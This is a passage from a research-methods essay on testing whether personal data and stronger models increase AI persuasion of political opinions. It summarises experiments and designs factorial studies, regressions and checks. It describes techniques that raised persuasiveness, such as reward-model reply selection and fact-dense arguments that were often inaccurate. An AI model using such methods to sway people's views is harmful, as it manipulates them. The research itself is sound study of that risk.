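Correct details can also make a message less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to judge a flood-barrier project in a fictional city. Experts recommended setting aside a budget for the project's risks. An assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated, using the same counterarguments with everyone.

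For half the participants, the assistant explained these arguments through the person's job, studies or hobbies, a technique called contextualization. Its tone was either neutral or warm, with greetings, praise and emojis. The study measured persuasion by how much people's confidence in the experts fell, on a scale from 0 to 100.

The neutral assistant that didn't tailor anything was the most persuasive. Contextualization alone reduced its effect by 7.1 points and warmth alone by 7.2, but a positive interaction of 11.3 points offset most of the loss when the two were combined. The warm, contextualized assistant was 3.6 points less persuasive than the neutral, untailored one, a difference that could easily be chance. Contextualization therefore made the assistant less persuasive when its tone was neutral but not when it was warm. Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal references fit a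 friendly assistant and clash with a detached one.

Length may also explain the penalty. Contextualized answers were about 21 words longer, and the added analogies contained nothing about the budget. When the researchers adjusted for length and readability, the separate penalties for contextualization and warmth were no longer significant, though the interaction remained. Because tailoring itself changed the length, the adjustment can't show which of the two mattered. A comparison group given equally long analogies about somebody else's hobby could have helped separate them. The researchers also told only the contextualized groups that the assistant would use their details, so some of the penalty may come from the announcement.

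The effect on confidence didn't carry over to decisions. In every group, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat. The result also concerns only how the assistant presented its arguments, since it couldn't choose different ones for different people. But it suggests that in experiments with nested profiles, the prompt should give the same instruction at every level about whether to mention personal details openly. Otherwise the assistant may mention jobs and hobbies more often when profiles are richer, and the harm from that could hide a benefit from better-chosen arguments.

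### What a generic chatbot learns during the conversation

A generic chatbot can learn about a person from their replies, which reduces the measured gain from adding a profile. This reduction may be larger for stronger models. In the earlier example with the two-message formula, a model that could predict 10% of the variation from the conversation alone gained about 0.26 points from a profile. A weaker model that used the profile equally well but could predict only 2% from the conversation would gain about 0.61 points.

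How much people reveal to a generic model depends on the task. In the DeepSeek study, participants in every group began by telling the chatbot whether their main concern was economic, ecological, medical or moral. The generic model could respond to that concern, which left less for the profile to add. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, people argued for randomly assigned sides, so their messages probably revealed less about their own views.

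Single messages avoid the problem because the model writes them before the person has said anything. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* included both formats and found that a direct six-turn conversation with GPT-4 persuaded people about as much as one generic message. Whatever people revealed in those six turns gave the model no visible advantage. Newer models may make better use of such information, so an experiment could test each profile level in both formats. If profile data helped more in single messages than in conversations, that would be consistent with the model learning about people during the conversation, although the formats also differ in other ways.

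Researchers can also directly measure how much a model learns about people during a conversation. They give a separate model the participants' side of the generic conversations, have it guess each participant's profile, and score the guesses against the real answers. If the guesses are better after conversations with a stronger model, that model is drawing more information out of people. The conversational gain is still the relevant number for forecasting what a stored profile will add in everyday use, because people reveal themselves to real assistants too. The single-message gain is better for studying the value of the data itself.

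### Checking the messages and the profiles

A gain of zero can mean that tailoring doesn't help or that the model didn't tailor. A manipulation check, which tests whether an experiment changed what it was supposed to change, can distinguish the two.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* has the most thorough check in these studies of how profiles changed the messages. The researchers converted each AI text into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning, and plotted the embeddings in two dimensions. Generic and microtargeted messages formed separate clusters, so the profiles had changed the text. But when the researchers had GPT-4o summarize each text's main argument in one sentence, the summaries overlapped heavily across the groups.

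The paper treats the overlap as a strength because it means the groups differed in presentation, not in the quality of their arguments. But the profiles seem mainly to have changed how GPT-4 worded the same arguments, and tailoring has the most to gain from giving Ann and Ben different ones. The null result may therefore be weak evidence about a model that chooses its arguments to suit the person, although a one-sentence summary could miss differences in emphasis. Salvi and colleagues likewise found that pronouns, emotional words and reading difficulty were very similar with and without a profile.

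Asking participants is easier but less informative. Yazan and colleagues found that people in the contextualized groups rated the answers as much more personalized, which confirms that they noticed the tailoring. Xi and colleagues checked only whether the personalized groups reported a better experience with the chatbot. Those groups did (p = 0.03), but people can enjoy a conversation for reasons unrelated to personalization. Asking participants can also miss tailoring that works without being noticed.

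A stricter test is to show a separate model one message and two profiles, the recipient's and a stranger's, and have it pick the profile the message was written for. Accuracy near 50% means the separate model can't tell which profile was used. Running this test at each level shows whether the persuading model used the information added at that level at all.

The profiles also need checking. A summary of past chats may include a question that someone asked for a friend, or a job they have since left. Researchers can show participants their profiles after the final opinion rating, when doing so can no longer affect the result, and ask them to mark anything false or out of date. Simplifying correct answers can also introduce errors. The donation experiments measured politics on a six-point scale but sorted people into left and right, so someone barely left of center got the same appeal as someone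 on the far left.

Researchers can also keep a few survey answers out of the profile and test how well a model predicts them from each level of information. If chat summaries predict the answers no better than demographics do, the summaries may add little new information. Better predictions would show that the summaries add information about the person, but not that they help predict which argument will work.

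### From thin profiles to rich ones

None of these experiments gave a model more than a few survey answers. The experiments found small or uncertain gains, and researchers disagree about what those gains imply for richer data.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), which began the debate, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts inserted participants' survey details into GPT-4 prompts during the study. They found that the resulting messages had no significant advantage over untargeted ones. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz replied in a letter that this finding didn't settle whether AI can make personalized persuasion work. According to Yazan and colleagues' summary, Teeny and Matz argued that tailoring to a trait shouldn't help if the person gives that trait little weight, and that tailoring to personality or moral values should work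 better than tailoring to demographics.

In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) acknowledged that they had tested only one model with one way of prompting it, and they expected gains with stronger models or different designs. They described their result as a possible "lower bound" on what language models can do with microtargeting. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, the working paper that preceded their article, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) thought it notable that even a small amount of personal information had an effect, and expected that detailed behavioral data could make the effect stronger. That argument is weaker now that the correction has made it uncertain whether the profile had any effect.

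The null results are weaker evidence against growth than they look, because most of the experiments couldn't detect small gains. The two experiments in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* had 1,862 and 1,819 participants, each split across four kinds of AI persuasion and two control conditions. The messages moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points, and the researchers estimate that the experiments could reliably detect differences between treatments of more than about 1.5 points. They could therefore have missed a gain of 0.4 points from demographics, and a rise to 0.8 points from richer data. The results do make it unlikely that a few demographic and political facts increase a generic message's effect by half.

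These results may not be a lower bound, because more data could reduce the gain if it leads to irrelevant references or introduces errors. In the flood-barrier experiment, which used a newer model, the neutral assistant did worse with accurate details about each person than without them. A study of nested profiles should therefore use a two-sided test, which can detect a fall from one level to the next as well as a rise.

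## Choosing models that differ in capability

Researchers can add a layer to a profile without changing anything else, but to vary capability they have to choose among existing models, which differ in many ways at once. They therefore have to decide which of these differences count as capability.

The choice of models depends on what researchers want to learn. To forecast how much personalization will matter when people switch to next year's assistants, they should compare successive releases and treat every change between them, including post-training, as part of the treatment. To find out whether larger models make better use of personal data, they should compare models of different sizes with the same post-training. The two comparisons can give different results.

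### Ways to rank models

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in a model's first large-scale training on text. For open models, the usual estimate is six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Models can be compared by tenfold increases in compute, and the measure doesn't depend on a choice of test. But companies rarely publish it for their strongest models. Hackenburg and colleagues relied on outside estimates for OpenAI's models, and their tables list GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in one place and 1.5 × 10²⁶ in another. By their measurements, a fourfold difference in compute corresponds to about 1 point of persuasion.

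Release dates within one family, such as successive GPT or Claude models, are easy to establish and match what the public experiences. However, comparing models by date combines the effects of every change the company made between releases. The newer release may also be a smaller, cheaper model, so it isn't always stronger.

Benchmark scores measure what a model can do, regardless of how its developer achieved it, but scores on different benchmarks rise at different rates. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that between June 2024 and December 2025, the accuracy of leading models rose from 54% to 93% on graduate-level science questions, from 32% to 65% on software engineering tasks and from 1% to 41% on research-level mathematics. A personalization gain that rose steadily with one of these scores could seem to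 jump or stall when plotted against another. A benchmark that leading models have nearly mastered also can't distinguish the newest ones. Researchers should therefore name the benchmark in the preregistration.

Ranking models by how persuasive they are without a profile can bias the results, because the same generic group is used to measure both capability and gain. If a model's generic group happens to come out 0.5 points too high, the model looks more capable and its gain looks 0.5 points smaller. Chance alone then makes gains seem to shrink as capability rises. Splitting the generic group in two solves this, with one half used to rank the model and the other to calculate its gain.

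### Persuasion and scale in the British experiments

The British experiments on political persuasion provide the best evidence on scale. The results appeared in *Science* on 4 December 2025 (Hackenburg and Margetts, *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, 2025). Between December 2024 and May 2025, 42,357 people discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. They gave 76,977 responses, because many took part more than once. A computer randomly assigned each person an issue, a model and one of eight persuasion strategies, and randomly determined whether the model had information about the person. Most of the control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic, such as dogs or working from home.

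Hackenburg and colleagues isolated the effect of scale by giving ten open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters, the same training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Each tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 points to the persuasive effect (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). The effect was 1.2 points for the smallest model and 8.7 points for the largest.

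The pattern was much less clear for the seven models that their developers had post-trained. Their estimated return was 0.32 points per tenfold increase in compute, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Across all 17 models, the return was 1.59 points (1.07 to 2.13). The interval for developer-trained models includes 1.59, so their result doesn't show that scale has stopped mattering. But compute poorly predicted which of them were most persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 (10.51 points) and xAI's Grok-3 (9.05), although they had an estimated 5 and 12 times as much compute, respectively.

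Models with about the same compute can differ widely in persuasiveness:

| Models | Persuasive effects | Gap | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 and March 2025 | 8.62 and 11.76 | 3.1 | OpenAI's post-training |
| Qwen1.5 72B, in two chat versions | 6.26 and 8.68 | 2.4 | Post-training by the researchers or by the developer |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen1.5 32B | 5.24 and 7.35 | 2.1 | Model size and training text |

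The two models in the last row had the same post-training and similar training compute. A small model trained on a lot of text can therefore use as much compute as a larger model trained on less, without being equally persuasive.

The better-known figure for the gap between the GPT-4o versions is 3.5 points, but it includes conversations in which the researchers had added their own persuasion training. Comparing only the unmodified versions gives 3.15. The UK AI Security Institute, which led the study with Oxford, writes in *How do AI models persuade?* that the gap exceeds what a hundredfold increase in compute would bring. However, the predicted gain from that increase, based on unmodified models, is 3.19 points, which is about equal to the like-for-like gap. If the two versions are the same size, which OpenAI has not confirmed, seven months of changes to one product still increased persuasion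 by about as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would.

The researchers could also change a model's rank themselves. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict how persuasive a reply would be, had it score at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and sent the highest-scoring one. This added 2.32 points for the Llama models and brought the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 8.97 points, about level with the August 2024 GPT-4o. Training models to imitate some 9,000 successful conversations added only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. Dalmiere and colleagues likewise found that one 8-billion-parameter model changed attitudes by different amounts at successive stages of post-training, with two of the stages differing by 0.30 standard deviations.

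Much of the variation in persuasiveness was associated with the number of factual claims a model made. Telling models to focus on facts and evidence raised their effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points. With that instruction, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Talking with GPT-4o persuaded people 41% more than reading a single message it had written, and over a third of the conversations' effect remained after a month. None of these advantages requires knowing anything about the person in advance.

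### Models are a sample too

The seven developer-trained models were used in nearly 20,000 conversations in total, yet the interval for their return to scale was 3 points wide. More participants would not have narrowed it much, because its width depends on how closely seven models follow a line.

The same problem applies to a trend in the personalization gain. Suppose that model j has capability xⱼ and its measured gain is

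Gⱼ = a + b·xⱼ + uⱼ + eⱼ

Here b is the growth per step of capability, uⱼ is whatever else is particular to that model, such as its post-training, and eⱼ is sampling error. If u has a standard deviation of τ across models and e has a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of b is

√[(τ² + σ²) / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²]

Recruiting more people reduces σ but leaves τ unchanged. With four models at capability steps 0, 1, 2 and 3, and τ at 0.3 points, the standard error of the estimated growth per step would be 0.13 points even with unlimited participants. A line through four points leaves only two degrees of freedom (spare data points for judging the scatter), so the 95% interval would be about ±0.58 points. This study would probably miss growth of 0.2 points per step. Twelve models spread evenly over the same range would narrow the interval to ±0.20 points.

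This assumes that the models are independent, but successive versions from one company are not, because they share data and training methods. We learn less about AI in general from twelve models made by two companies than from twelve made by six.

Researchers can also ask a narrower question, such as whether the gain is larger with the March 2025 GPT-4o than with the August 2024 version. Two models are then enough, and the only sample size that matters is the number of participants. But the answer applies only to those two versions, and attributing the difference to capability would require more models.

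Combining past studies helps less than you might expect from how many there are. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* compared three groups of models with only three to five entries each and found no significant differences. It grouped GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini together, although the British experiments found a 3-point gap between two versions of GPT-4o alone.

### What the study found about personalization

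Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of personalizing:

- **Prompting:** the model received the person's starting opinion, from 0 to 100, and their written explanation of it.
- **Training on personalized conversations:** about half of the persuasive conversations used to train the model came with information about the participant.
- **Personalized selection of replies:** the GPT-4o version that scored candidate replies also saw the person's profile.

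In the second and third studies, profiles also included each person's age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in their starting opinion, and how important the issue was to them.

Across all methods and studies, the average gain was 0.43 points, with a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.64. In the third study, 3.6% of the personalized group dropped out, compared with 3.0% of the generic group. Counting everyone who dropped out as unpersuaded lowered the overall gain only slightly, to 0.41 points.

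The supplement doesn't report the gain for each model. It breaks the gain down by study, by type of model and by whether the model had extra persuasion training. These are the results without that training:

| Study and models | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, first conversation: open models | 0.06 | −0.54 to 0.66 |
| Study 1, first conversation: developer-trained models | −0.06 | −0.77 to 0.65 |
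| Study 1, second conversation: GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.62 | 0.23 to 1.01 |
| Study 2: open models | 0.25 | −0.43 to 0.93 |
| Study 2: developer-trained models | −0.20 | −1.55 to 1.16 |
| Study 3: developer-trained models | 0.77 | 0.12 to 1.42 |

The last row isn't good evidence that gains grow with model capability, even though it has the newest models and the largest gain. Study 3 also used richer profiles than Study 1, so data and capability rose together, and the row's interval overlaps all the others.

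The two conversations in Study 1 show how much a gain can vary without a change in capability. Both used the same prompting method, and about three-quarters of the first conversation's results for developer-trained models came from the same GPT-4o. Yet the estimated gain was −0.06 in one and 0.62 in the other. The difference may be due to the issues covered, which numbered 10 in the first conversation and nearly 700 in the second, or to chance.

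The average gain is 0.35 points for the open models and 0.48 for the developer-trained ones. These averages give more weight to more precise results and include models with persuasion training. The difference of 0.13 has an interval from −0.30 to 0.56, which is compatible with no growth or with a gain that more than doubles. The averages also combine results from the three methods. In the conditions with personalized selection, the same GPT-4o scorer used the profile regardless of which model wrote the replies, which hides differences in how well the models themselves used it.

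A reanalysis could estimate the gain for each model, since the computer assigned models and personalization independently, but it probably wouldn't settle whether stronger models gain more. Each GPT-4o version had about 5,300 conversations in Study 3. Judging by the published errors, the difference between their gains would have a margin of error of about ±1.2 points, nearly three times the average gain of 0.43 points. The profiles also held little information compared with a year of private chats. This result is good evidence that a small amount of information helps slightly, averaged over these models, but it is almost no evidence about whether the gain grows with more data or stronger models.

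### Newer models in the 2026 benchmark

Chen and colleagues tested seven newer models on 19,145 American participants in August and November 2025. The models argued about either raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour or letting immigrants without legal status pay in-state college tuition. The researchers measured the share of participants who sided with the model, not points on a 0–100 scale.

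In August, the models shifted 20.3% of people on immigration, compared with 13.5% for a campaign-style video. On the minimum wage, they shifted 13.6%, compared with 5.9% for an ad from an earlier study, after that study's result was adjusted to match the new participants. Claude models ranked first in both months.

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have substantially increased political persuasiveness. Their comparison of generations is weaker than that suggests. These are the effects on minimum-wage opinions, in percentage points:

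| Company | August model | Effect | November model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.1 | Gemini 3 | 13.6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 11.7 | GPT-5 | 14.5 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 12.7 | Grok 4 | 10.7 |

Grok 4 appeared in both rounds, and its effect fell by 2 points, most likely because the design changed. In August the models argued against a higher minimum wage with every participant, while in November they argued against whatever view the participant held. Testing the same model in both rounds gives a rough measure of how much the new conditions altered the results.

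The newer models improved relative to Grok 4. Anthropic's lead grew from 3.2 to 6.0 points and Google's from 1.4 to 2.9, while OpenAI went from 1.0 behind to 3.8 ahead. The immigration results moved in the same direction. But only OpenAI's change on the minimum wage comes close to statistical significance, and the method assumes that the new design affected every model equally. Testing that assumption would require two or three anchor models instead of one.

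The benchmark also shows that a high score on a general test isn't a reliable measure of persuasiveness. xAI reported that Grok 4 scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. That was about twice the score of OpenAI's earlier o3 model, but Grok 4 was the least persuasive of the four models in November.

These experiments did not randomly assign anyone to a model with a profile, so they update the evidence on the persuasive effect but not on the personalization gain.

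### Keeping the comparison fair

A study should record each model's exact version, not just its product name, because "GPT-4o" covers two versions that were 3 points apart. Some names automatically point to a company's latest version, so researchers should request a dated version where one exists and log the version and date of every conversation. They should also test all the models during the same weeks.

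A study should give every model the same prompts, and it needs at least two because a single prompt can favor one model. In the November round, GPT-5 shifted more people than Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a plain instruction to persuade (20.4% versus 17.4%), but fewer with an instruction to use information (11.0% versus 20.3%). Each prompt needs a personalized and a generic version, and the study should report the gain separately for each prompt. To find the most that each model can achieve, researchers can choose its best prompt in a pretest with other participants.

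Answer length needs similar care. The typical chatbot wrote 614 words per conversation in August and 757 in November, although participants wrote 68 in both rounds. Longer answers hold more facts, so some of a newer model's advantage may come from length alone. For measuring the gain from personalization, the most important step is giving the personalized and generic versions of each model the same length limit. Using one limit for all models also removes length as an explanation for differences between them, but it may hold back a model that would use the extra words well. A smaller group without the limit would show how much this matters.

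Web search, memory and extra time to reason can change what a model does with a profile. In the main comparison, researchers should turn these features off or give every model the same ones. To study products as people use them, researchers can add a condition with each product's normal features and describe the result as an effect of the whole product.

Weak models can also cause more participants to drop out. In the first British study, 10.6% of people assigned to the smallest model left before giving a final opinion, compared with 2.4% for one of the larger models. Researchers should report dropout for every combination of model and profile, and check whether the result changes when they count those who left as unpersuaded. They should also count refusals, because a model that declines to use personal details may show no gain because of its post-training, even if it could use them well.

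Companies withdraw old models, sometimes before a follow-up study can use them. Open models are the safest reference models because researchers can store a copy and run it years later. For closed models, the only reliable method is to test the old and new versions side by side while both are available. A study's records should include the date each model became unavailable, so that later researchers know which comparisons they can still repeat.

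Results should also be reported with the release dates of the models tested. The newest model in the British experiments is from spring 2025 and the newest in the benchmark is from November 2025, so both predate the models of late 2026. The flood-barrier experiment used the more recent GPT-5.4 but had no second model for comparison. The gain of 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute and the gain of 0.43 points are therefore useful starting points for planning a new study, but they don't measure current assistants.

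## Crossing profile richness with model generation

Suppose a company replaces an assistant that knew only its users' demographics with one that runs a newer model and also reads summaries of their past chats. In an experiment, the old product moves opinions by 8.3 points and the new one by 13.5. The 5.2-point rise could come from the newer model, the richer data or both, and no analysis of these two groups can separate their effects.

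A generic arm for each model shows how much of the improvement doesn't depend on personal data. If the old model moves people 8.0 points without a profile and the new one moves them 12.0, that difference accounts for 4.0 of the 5.2 points. The remaining 1.2 points are growth in the personalization gain, from 0.3 to 1.5. But the chat summaries might have raised the old model's gain just as much, or the new model might have reached 1.5 with demographics alone. Denying assistants access to past chats would prevent the growth only in the first case.

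Researchers can separate these explanations by randomizing the model and the profile level independently, so that each model works with the same mix of profiles. Comparing the first and third British studies can't separate them, because both the model and the profile level changed between those studies.

Partial overlap between the two factors also makes their estimated effects less precise. If newer models usually get richer profiles and the correlation between the factors is 0.9, the variance of each estimated effect is about five times what it would be with independent assignment.

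A memory system can change several things at once, because it may add both a stored profile and a long earlier conversation to the prompt. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) varies the two independently across 13 conditions in a study of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. The conditions include conversations that match the person in the profile, conversations that don't, and an analytical conversation with no profile to measure the effect of length.

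### A four-by-four layout

A full experiment could cross four profile levels with four model generations, which gives 16 groups (cells), plus a control group that has no persuasive conversation. Every participant fills in the whole profile before the computer assigns a cell. The invented figures below are persuasive effects in points, relative to the control group.

| Profile | Model 1 (oldest) | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 (newest) |
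|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (generic) | 8.0 | 9.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 |
| Demographics | 8.3 | 9.8 | 11.4 | 12.4 |
| Plus values questionnaire | 8.4 | 10.1 | 11.8 | 12.9 |
| Plus chat summaries | 8.5 | 10.3 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

Each quantity of interest is a difference between cells:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of Model 4 with chat summaries | 13.5 − 12.0 | 1.5 |
| Growth with data, from demographics to chat summaries, for Model 4 | 13.5 − 12.4 | 1.1 |
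| Growth with capability, from Model 1 to Model 4, with chat summaries | (13.5 − 12.0) − (8.5 − 8.0) | 1.0 |
| Extra growth when both rise | (13.5 − 12.4) − (8.5 − 8.3) | 0.9 |

The company's upgrade went from the second cell in the first column to the bottom cell in the last column. Of the 1.2 points of growth, 0.2 comes from giving the old model richer data, 0.1 comes from giving the new model the old data, and the other 0.9 appears only when both change.

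There is no single correct way to divide those 0.9 points between data and capability. If the company had upgraded the memory first, the data would appear to add 0.2 points and the model 1.0. In the opposite order, the model would appear to add 0.1 and the data 1.1. A study should therefore report all three components instead of a "share due to data".

The middle rows and columns show the shape of the growth. For Model 4, each new layer of data adds slightly more than the last (0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 points). If the gain had jumped to 1.4 with demographics and then leveled off, the top and bottom rows would barely change, but the forecast for even richer data would be much lower.

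### The regression and its coefficients

A regression uses all 17 groups at once:

Y = b₀ + b₁S + b₂T + b₃C + b₄D + b₅(D × C) + person + issue + model + e

Y is the final opinion, scored so that higher numbers are closer to the position the model argues for. Control participants also need an assigned position so that their opinions can be scored the same way. S is the starting opinion minus the sample's average, and T is 1 for anyone who had a persuasive conversation and 0 for the control group. C is the model generation and D is the profile level, each numbered from 0 to 3 and set to 0 for the control group. The last term, e, is the variation the other terms don't explain.

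Fitting this equation to the 16 cells above gives the values in the last column:

| Coefficient | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | Final opinion of a control participant with an average starting opinion | – |
| b₁ | How much of a one-point difference in starting opinion remains at the end | – |
| b₂ | Persuasive effect of the oldest model with no profile | 8.2 |
| b₃ | What each newer generation adds to the effect with no profile | 1.3 |
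| b₄ | What each profile level adds with the oldest model | 0.16 |
| b₅ | How much more each profile level adds with each newer generation | 0.12 |

b₂ is 8.2 rather than 8.0 because the cells don't quite lie on the straight lines that the equation fits. b₄ is the value of richer data only where C is 0, though people often misread it as the general value. With the newest model, each profile level adds 0.16 + 3 × 0.12, or about 0.5 points.

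The terms for person, issue and model allow for differences that the other variables miss. Some people end up more favorable than their starting opinion would predict, some issues are easier to argue, and a model may be more persuasive than is typical for its generation because of its post-training. The person term is useful only if each person has several conversations, since otherwise the regression can't distinguish it from e.

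These terms also need to apply to the gain. If a model term only raises or lowers all of a model's results, the regression treats every model of the same capability as benefiting equally from a profile. If that is false, the regression will understate the uncertainty in how the gain grows with capability. The usual remedy is to let the coefficient on D vary by model and by issue. Four models are too few to estimate that variation well, so a study of this size may do better to limit its conclusions to those four.

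### Why the product term has to stay

Without the D × C term, the regression would estimate that each profile level adds 0.33 points. That is the average over these four models, but it is twice the oldest model's gain and two-thirds of the newest model's.

Researchers often leave interaction terms out when they analyze factorial experiments. Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2019), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, found 27 factorial field experiments published in five leading economics journals between 2007 and 2017, 19 of which omitted interactions from their main analysis. The three researchers restored the missing terms in the 15 that had public data. About a quarter of the estimates changed sign, and 29 of the 55 that had been statistically significant no longer were.

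Testing the interaction first and dropping it if it isn't significant doesn't solve the problem. Muralidharan and colleagues show that most experiments are too small to detect an interaction, so this procedure nearly always drops the term, even when the interaction is real. They recommend reporting the version with all the interactions.

The equation above assumes that the gain is zero with no profile and rises by the same amount at each level of richness. It therefore can't separate the benefit stronger models get from having any profile from the extra benefit they get from a richer one. For example, if any profile, thin or rich, adds 0.4 points with the oldest model and 1.0 with the newest, the newest model gains no more from a rich profile than from a thin one. Yet b₅ would be positive, because profiles of every kind became more valuable. Adding a term for having any profile, along with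 its product with C, fixes this. The coefficient on D × C then measures only whether stronger models get more out of richer profiles. In the 16-cell example, it is 0.15.

### What each missing cell costs

Sixteen cells are expensive, and researchers may want to drop some. What they lose depends on which ones:

| Cells kept | Number | What the study can't measure |
|---|---|---|
| All models, with chat summaries only | 4 | The gain or any kind of growth |
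| Newest model, with all four profiles | 4 | Growth with capability, extra growth |
| All models, with no profile and with chat summaries | 8 | Growth with data beyond the first profile, extra growth |
| Oldest and newest models, with demographics and with chat summaries | 4 | The gain, growth with capability |
| Oldest and newest models, with no profile, demographics and chat summaries | 6 | Whether growth is steady between the extremes |

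Dalmiere and colleagues gave every model a profile, as in the first row. Their results can show which training stage produced the more persuasive model, but not which model made better use of the profile.

The design in the fourth row has no generic arm, but it can still measure the extra growth when both factors rise, because the generic effects cancel. It can't show whether either profile helped. The six cells in the last row are the fewest that can measure the gain and all three kinds of growth, though only for the two models tested.

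Muralidharan and colleagues suggest leaving the combined-treatment cell empty when researchers mainly want the separate effect of each treatment. That frees participants for the other groups and makes those estimates more precise. The advice doesn't suit this test because it would leave out the newest model with the richest profile, and the extra growth can't be calculated without that cell.

Dropping the control group does less damage, because gains in points don't need it.

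### Building the profile and conducting the conversation

The bottom row of the layout also requires choosing which model summarizes the past chats. If each generation writes its own summaries, the newest model both argues better and works from better summaries, and the "chat summaries" condition differs between columns. In the main experiment, one fixed model should therefore write the summaries for every cell.

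That leaves open which of the two jobs would drive growth in a real product. *POPI* (2025) describes personalization methods as having two parts: a function that infers a person's preferences from their data, and a function that uses the result to write a reply. When the result is a written summary, it can go to any model, including a newer one, without retraining the part that wrote it. Researchers can use this property to assign old and new models to each job separately, always starting from the same raw chats. These are invented gains:

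| | Old model converses | New model converses |
|---|---|---|
| Old model writes the summary | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| New model writes the summary | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Upgrading both the model that writes the profile summaries and the model that holds the conversation raises the personalization gain by 1.1 points. Upgrading only the summary model adds just 0.1 because the old conversational model can't do much with better summaries, while upgrading only the conversational model adds 0.5. The experiment needs just two generic arms, one for each conversational model, because those arms don't use a summary.

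*Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) made a comparison of this kind, although it tested how well models serve people's preferences, not how well they persuade. It gave summaries from several profile-building systems to two other models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B. The stronger model did better overall, and summaries from the paper's own system beat the alternatives with both models. So writing the summary and using it can both matter, but these results alone don't show whether better summaries help a stronger model more.

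A persuasion study should also keep the summaries from the two builders about equally long.

### When the opinion scale runs out

The 16-cell example doesn't account for the ceiling on the opinion scale, which limits how much a profile can add when the model is already persuasive. If a profile would raise everyone's rating by a small amount if there were no ceiling, the average rises by that amount multiplied by the share of people below 100.

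Suppose 10% of people end at 100 after talking with the generic older model and 40% after talking with the newer one:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| True gain is constant | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Measured gain | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| True gain grows | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Measured gain | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the first case the ceiling creates a decline that didn't happen, and in the second it hides growth of half a point.

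The simplest check for a ceiling is to report the share of people at the end of the scale in every cell. If that share is similar across models, the ceiling can't explain much of the difference between them. If it rises with stronger models, researchers can repeat the analysis among people who started far from the model's position. They should select these people by the opinion measured before random assignment, because selecting by final opinion would remove the people whose opinions changed most in the best-performing cells.

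A censored regression, which treats a rating of 100 as "100 or more", estimates what the gain would have been on a longer scale. The estimate depends on an assumption about how opinions are distributed above 100, so if it differs greatly from the ordinary regression's estimate, researchers should treat the difference as a warning and not automatically accept the censored estimate. Researchers can also simulate the effect of the ceiling before collecting the main data by taking ratings from a pilot, adding the same gain for every model, capping the results at 100 and checking how much growth or decline the analysis shows.

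A ceiling can reflect a real limit on persuasion. If a newer model fully convinces 40% of people without using their profiles, personal data can't convince them any further. The ordinary estimate then correctly describes how far opinion would move, while the censored estimate is more useful for judging how well the model uses the data. A better scale, such as one that adds statements fewer people fully accept, can reduce the conflict between the two estimates.

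### PRISM-X, a two-by-two inside a preference study

A recent experiment on what users prefer comes close to crossing the two factors with real people. In 2023, the PRISM project had 1,500 people from 75 countries rate AI replies, give their demographics and describe how they wanted AI to behave. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of them, from 52 countries, in September 2025. Each person talked with four models without knowing which was which:

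- a generic Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters
- the same model with further training on the pooled preferences of all PRISM participants
- the same model with further training that also learned a short code for each individual's preferences
- a Llama model that received information about the person in its prompt

Participants talked with four models about four topics: anything they liked, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. For each topic, they sent the same opening message to all four models, picked the best reply, continued the four conversations side by side for at least two minutes, and then ranked the models and rated them from 0 to 100.

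The individually trained model scored 5.78 points above the generic one, and the model trained on pooled preferences scored 4.33 above it. Pooled training therefore produced most of the same gain, and the benefit of knowing the individual is the difference, about 1.5 points. The model with personal information in its prompt scored 3.61 points below the generic one. It also wrote the shortest replies, and adjusting for length reduced the gap to 1.96 points.

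The prompted model contained the two-by-two. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant a version with 8 or 70 billion parameters. They separately randomized whether its prompt held only demographics or also the person's stated preferences and a summary of their past conversations and choices, written by GPT-4o. These are the ratings relative to the smaller model with the richer profile:

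| | Demographics only | Richer profile |
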